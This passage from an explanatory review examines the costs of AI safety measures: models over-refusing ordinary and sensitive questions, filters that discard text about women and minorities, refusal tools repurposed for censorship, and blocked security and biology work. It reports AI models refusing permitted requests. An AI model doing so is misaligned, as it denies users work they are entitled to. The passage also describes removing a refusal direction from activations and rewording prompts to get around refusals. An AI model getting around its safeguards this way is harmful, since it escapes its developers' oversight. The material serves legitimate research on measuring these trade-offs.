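If people in a country averaged 3.4 on a 1-to-4 scale and the model answered 2, it would score 1 − 1.4/3 ≈ 0.53.

Instruction-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of ordinary ones, such as how important family is. The clearest evidence about the cause comes from OLMo-32B, whose developers published versions from successive stages of post-training. It refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO, and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67 after DPO and stayed there after reinforcement learning.

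Accuracy on the remaining answers might have held steady only because the model stopped answering the questions it had forgotten, so Zahraei and colleagues also examined the refused questions. At the first token of a refusal, the model still gives some probability to each permitted answer. If "yes" has 2% and "no" has 6%, with the rest on words that begin a refusal, the model favours "no" by three to one. Across the models, these hidden answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely to sensitive questions. The researchers call the effect an alignment veto.

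When they suppressed a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal, the model stated the answer it had been leaning towards instead of refusing. They also copied activations from a run in which it answered about one country into a run in which it refused the same question about another. This reversed the decision in 42 of 48 cases, compared with 7 of 48 when they copied activations from the refusing run into the answering run.

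These answers could be recovered, so the training had not erased the knowledge behind them. For questions like these, users lose access to knowledge the model still has. That loss is easier to repair than one caused by filtering, because nobody has to teach the model anything. Sometimes rewording the question is enough. Asking how an average Iraqi would respond, instead of asking the model to imagine being Iraqi, reduced refusals and improved accuracy, though it also made the answers less varied than real opinion.

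The difference of 0.028 between hidden and open answers is small, and it did not reappear when the researchers expanded the set of sensitive questions to 222. The copying experiment covered only 8 of the 29 questions in a single model. By the researchers' classification, a veto explains the failures on 11 of the 29 questions. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but wrongly, and more permissive training would not correct those errors.

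The loss of usefulness also differs between countries. Models refused questions about Palestine most often, 35.2% of the time, even though their accuracy on the sensitive questions was higher for Palestine (0.73) than for Algeria (0.53). Models did slightly worse in the local language. In Arabic, they gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. But GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of any model with almost no extra refusals on sensitive questions, so developers do not have to accept this loss.

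### Whose writing filters discard

Filtering causes a different kind of loss, because the model never learns from the discarded text. The best-known early example is the C4 web collection, whose makers removed any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that terms describing minority groups became less common after this filtering. A word such as "gay" appears in pornography and insults, but also in health advice and autobiography, and matching words against a list does not separate these uses.

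Two other papers from 2021, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al.) and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al.), found a similar problem in models that researchers had made less toxic. These models became worse at handling minority dialects and text about minority groups. Toxicity scorers learn from labelled examples in which such language often appears beside abuse, so they can rate it as toxic even when it is harmless.

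Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same web pages. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and identified the people named in them. They then used public databases to classify these people by gender and by origin, either Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial category also includes minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

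| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| List of hateful terms | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

The filters for harmful text generally removed text about women more often than text about men of the same origin, though Perspective API removed text about post-colonial men and women at the same rate. Pornography partly explains the difference. Among Western women, the occupation that filters removed most often was pornographic actor, even though it is not one of the most common occupations of Western women in the samples. The developers presumably wanted some of this removal.

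Filtering has a modest effect on the whole collection. By the table's figures, the obscenity list would lower women's share of mentions from about 21.5% to about 21.2%. The choice of filter may matter more, because different filters remove different things. The most frequent matches on the obscenity list concerned sex, while those on the list of hateful terms included "slave" and "blacks", which appear in a great deal of ordinary writing about history. Another common classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Quality filters discarded far more text and were poor at finding harm. One removed 45% of all sentences but left 69.3% of those that the other filters had marked as harmful.

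Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people whom the pages mention and who are well known enough to appear in public databases. They did not count the people who wrote the pages, so their figures cannot show how much writing by women or dialect speakers a filter discards. The papers from 2021 come closer to answering that question, but they cover older filters and models.

### Tools that also serve censors

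Developers can deliberately misuse their control over what a model refuses. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that safety methods work equally well whatever their owner wants to suppress. A refusal dataset teaches a model to decline questions about nerve agents or about a massacre, depending on which questions the dataset contains.

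Chinese companies reportedly filter their training text with lists of politically forbidden keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, probably because a separate filter had caught it. Private owners can also influence a model's political answers. Changes to the system prompt of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, brought its answers closer to his political views.

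Censors have other tools, such as bans, which China has used to keep Western models out of the country. But omissions by an approved model may be harder to notice than a ban. Courts and legislation can protect users in democracies, but only where the courts are independent and the law covers private companies. Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping safety research, because models without safeguards could help criminals and have already featured in reported suicides. They call instead for disclosure to independent auditors, tests that outsiders can use to detect political suppression, and competition between developers.

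Their argument is persuasive about the methods but less persuasive about how much difference any particular piece of safety research makes, since keyword lists are old and easy to use. It does reveal a problem with trying to make removal last. Users of an open-weight model can often undo refusal training, and being able to do so protects them from a censor but also exposes others to misuse. Facts that a developer filtered out before pretraining are much harder to restore, including facts about a protest as well as facts about a pathogen.

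### Biologists and security researchers

Professionals who work on dangerous subjects for good reasons have the most to lose. A malware analyst has to ask what a malicious program does and how it avoids detection, and an attacker would ask the same questions. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that safety-trained models are especially likely to refuse harmless requests about analyzing malware and strengthening systems against attack. Kramár and colleagues' probe had similar trouble with harmless security questions.

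How much usefulness a refusal removes depends on what the person needs. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models complied every time with 263 of the rewritten requests. A student who wants to understand a kind of attack can therefore usually get help, but an engineer who needs working code to check whether a company's own servers are vulnerable may not. Safe completions are more useful than a bare refusal, but they withhold the same operational detail.

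A user can explain their purpose to a model that refuses, but has less room to contest a classifier's block. Jordan recorded such blocks separately because no further message could change them. Some products instead pass a blocked request to a weaker model as a fallback. Suppose the strong model completes 80% of tasks and the weaker one 60%. If an ordinary user has one request in a hundred blocked, the share of tasks completed falls from 80% to 79.2% with outright blocking, or to 79.8% with the fallback. If a virologist has half of all requests blocked, it falls to 40% with outright blocking, or to 70% with the fallback.

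A fallback is clearly better than nothing in this example, provided that the product shows when it has switched models. Otherwise, a virologist might take the weaker model's mistake for the stronger model's answer. The fallback also has to be weak enough to be safe, so it will help least with the most advanced work.

The usual remedy is to verify who users are and relax the safeguards for those with a legitimate need. A user's employer or research record can be evidence of a purpose that isn't clear from the prompt. This approach works best for refusals and classifiers, which a developer can adjust for each account. If the training data was filtered, the developer has to offer a second version of the model with the missing knowledge restored, or give the model a database to consult.

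Verification has its own drawbacks. Many people who find security flaws work independently, so they may have no employer to vouch for them. Attackers can steal an approved account, so the developer still has to monitor its use. By checking identities, the developer also learns who is asking about sensitive subjects, which is a particular concern if a government can demand the records.

### Why the losses cannot be added together

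After safety training, Sun and colleagues' smaller model scored 0.7 points lower on average across general tests and six points lower on one programming test, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 43 percentage points. These figures can't be added into a single measure of lost usefulness, because they are percentages of different things and the programming test is already part of the general average. Researchers chose the harmless prompts because models tend to refuse them, so the refusal rate would be far lower in ordinary conversations.

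The losses also interact. An answer is useful only if the model gives it and it is good enough, so the share of a person's requests that end well is

usefulness = Σ wₜ aₜ qₜ

Here wₜ is the share of that person's requests that concern subject t, aₜ is the share of those requests the model answers, and qₜ is the share of those answers that are good. A general benchmark estimates the average of q over many subjects. A test in a neighbouring field, such as the biology questions on which Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models did slightly worse, estimates q for one subject. An over-refusal test estimates a. None of these tests measures w, which differs from person to person.

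Suppose a model answers every question and 80% of its answers are good. After safety measures are added, it answers only 70% of biology questions, and 60% of those answers are good. In other subjects it still answers 99.9% of questions, and the answers are as good as before. For someone who asks about biology once in a hundred requests, the share of requests that get a good answer falls from 80% to 79.5%, which they would probably not notice. For a biologist who asks about it four times in five, the share falls to just under 50%. If one user in a thousand is such a biologist and the rest ask about biology once in a hundred requests, the average across all users is still 79.5%.

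*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that research on the safety tax has measured several distinct things under one name. It recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and task performance together, without assuming that a loss is inevitable. Developers would also need to report results separately for the groups most likely to be affected. Combining the results into a single figure would mean deciding how many ordinary users' small inconveniences equal one biologist's lost work, which developers can't determine from a benchmark.
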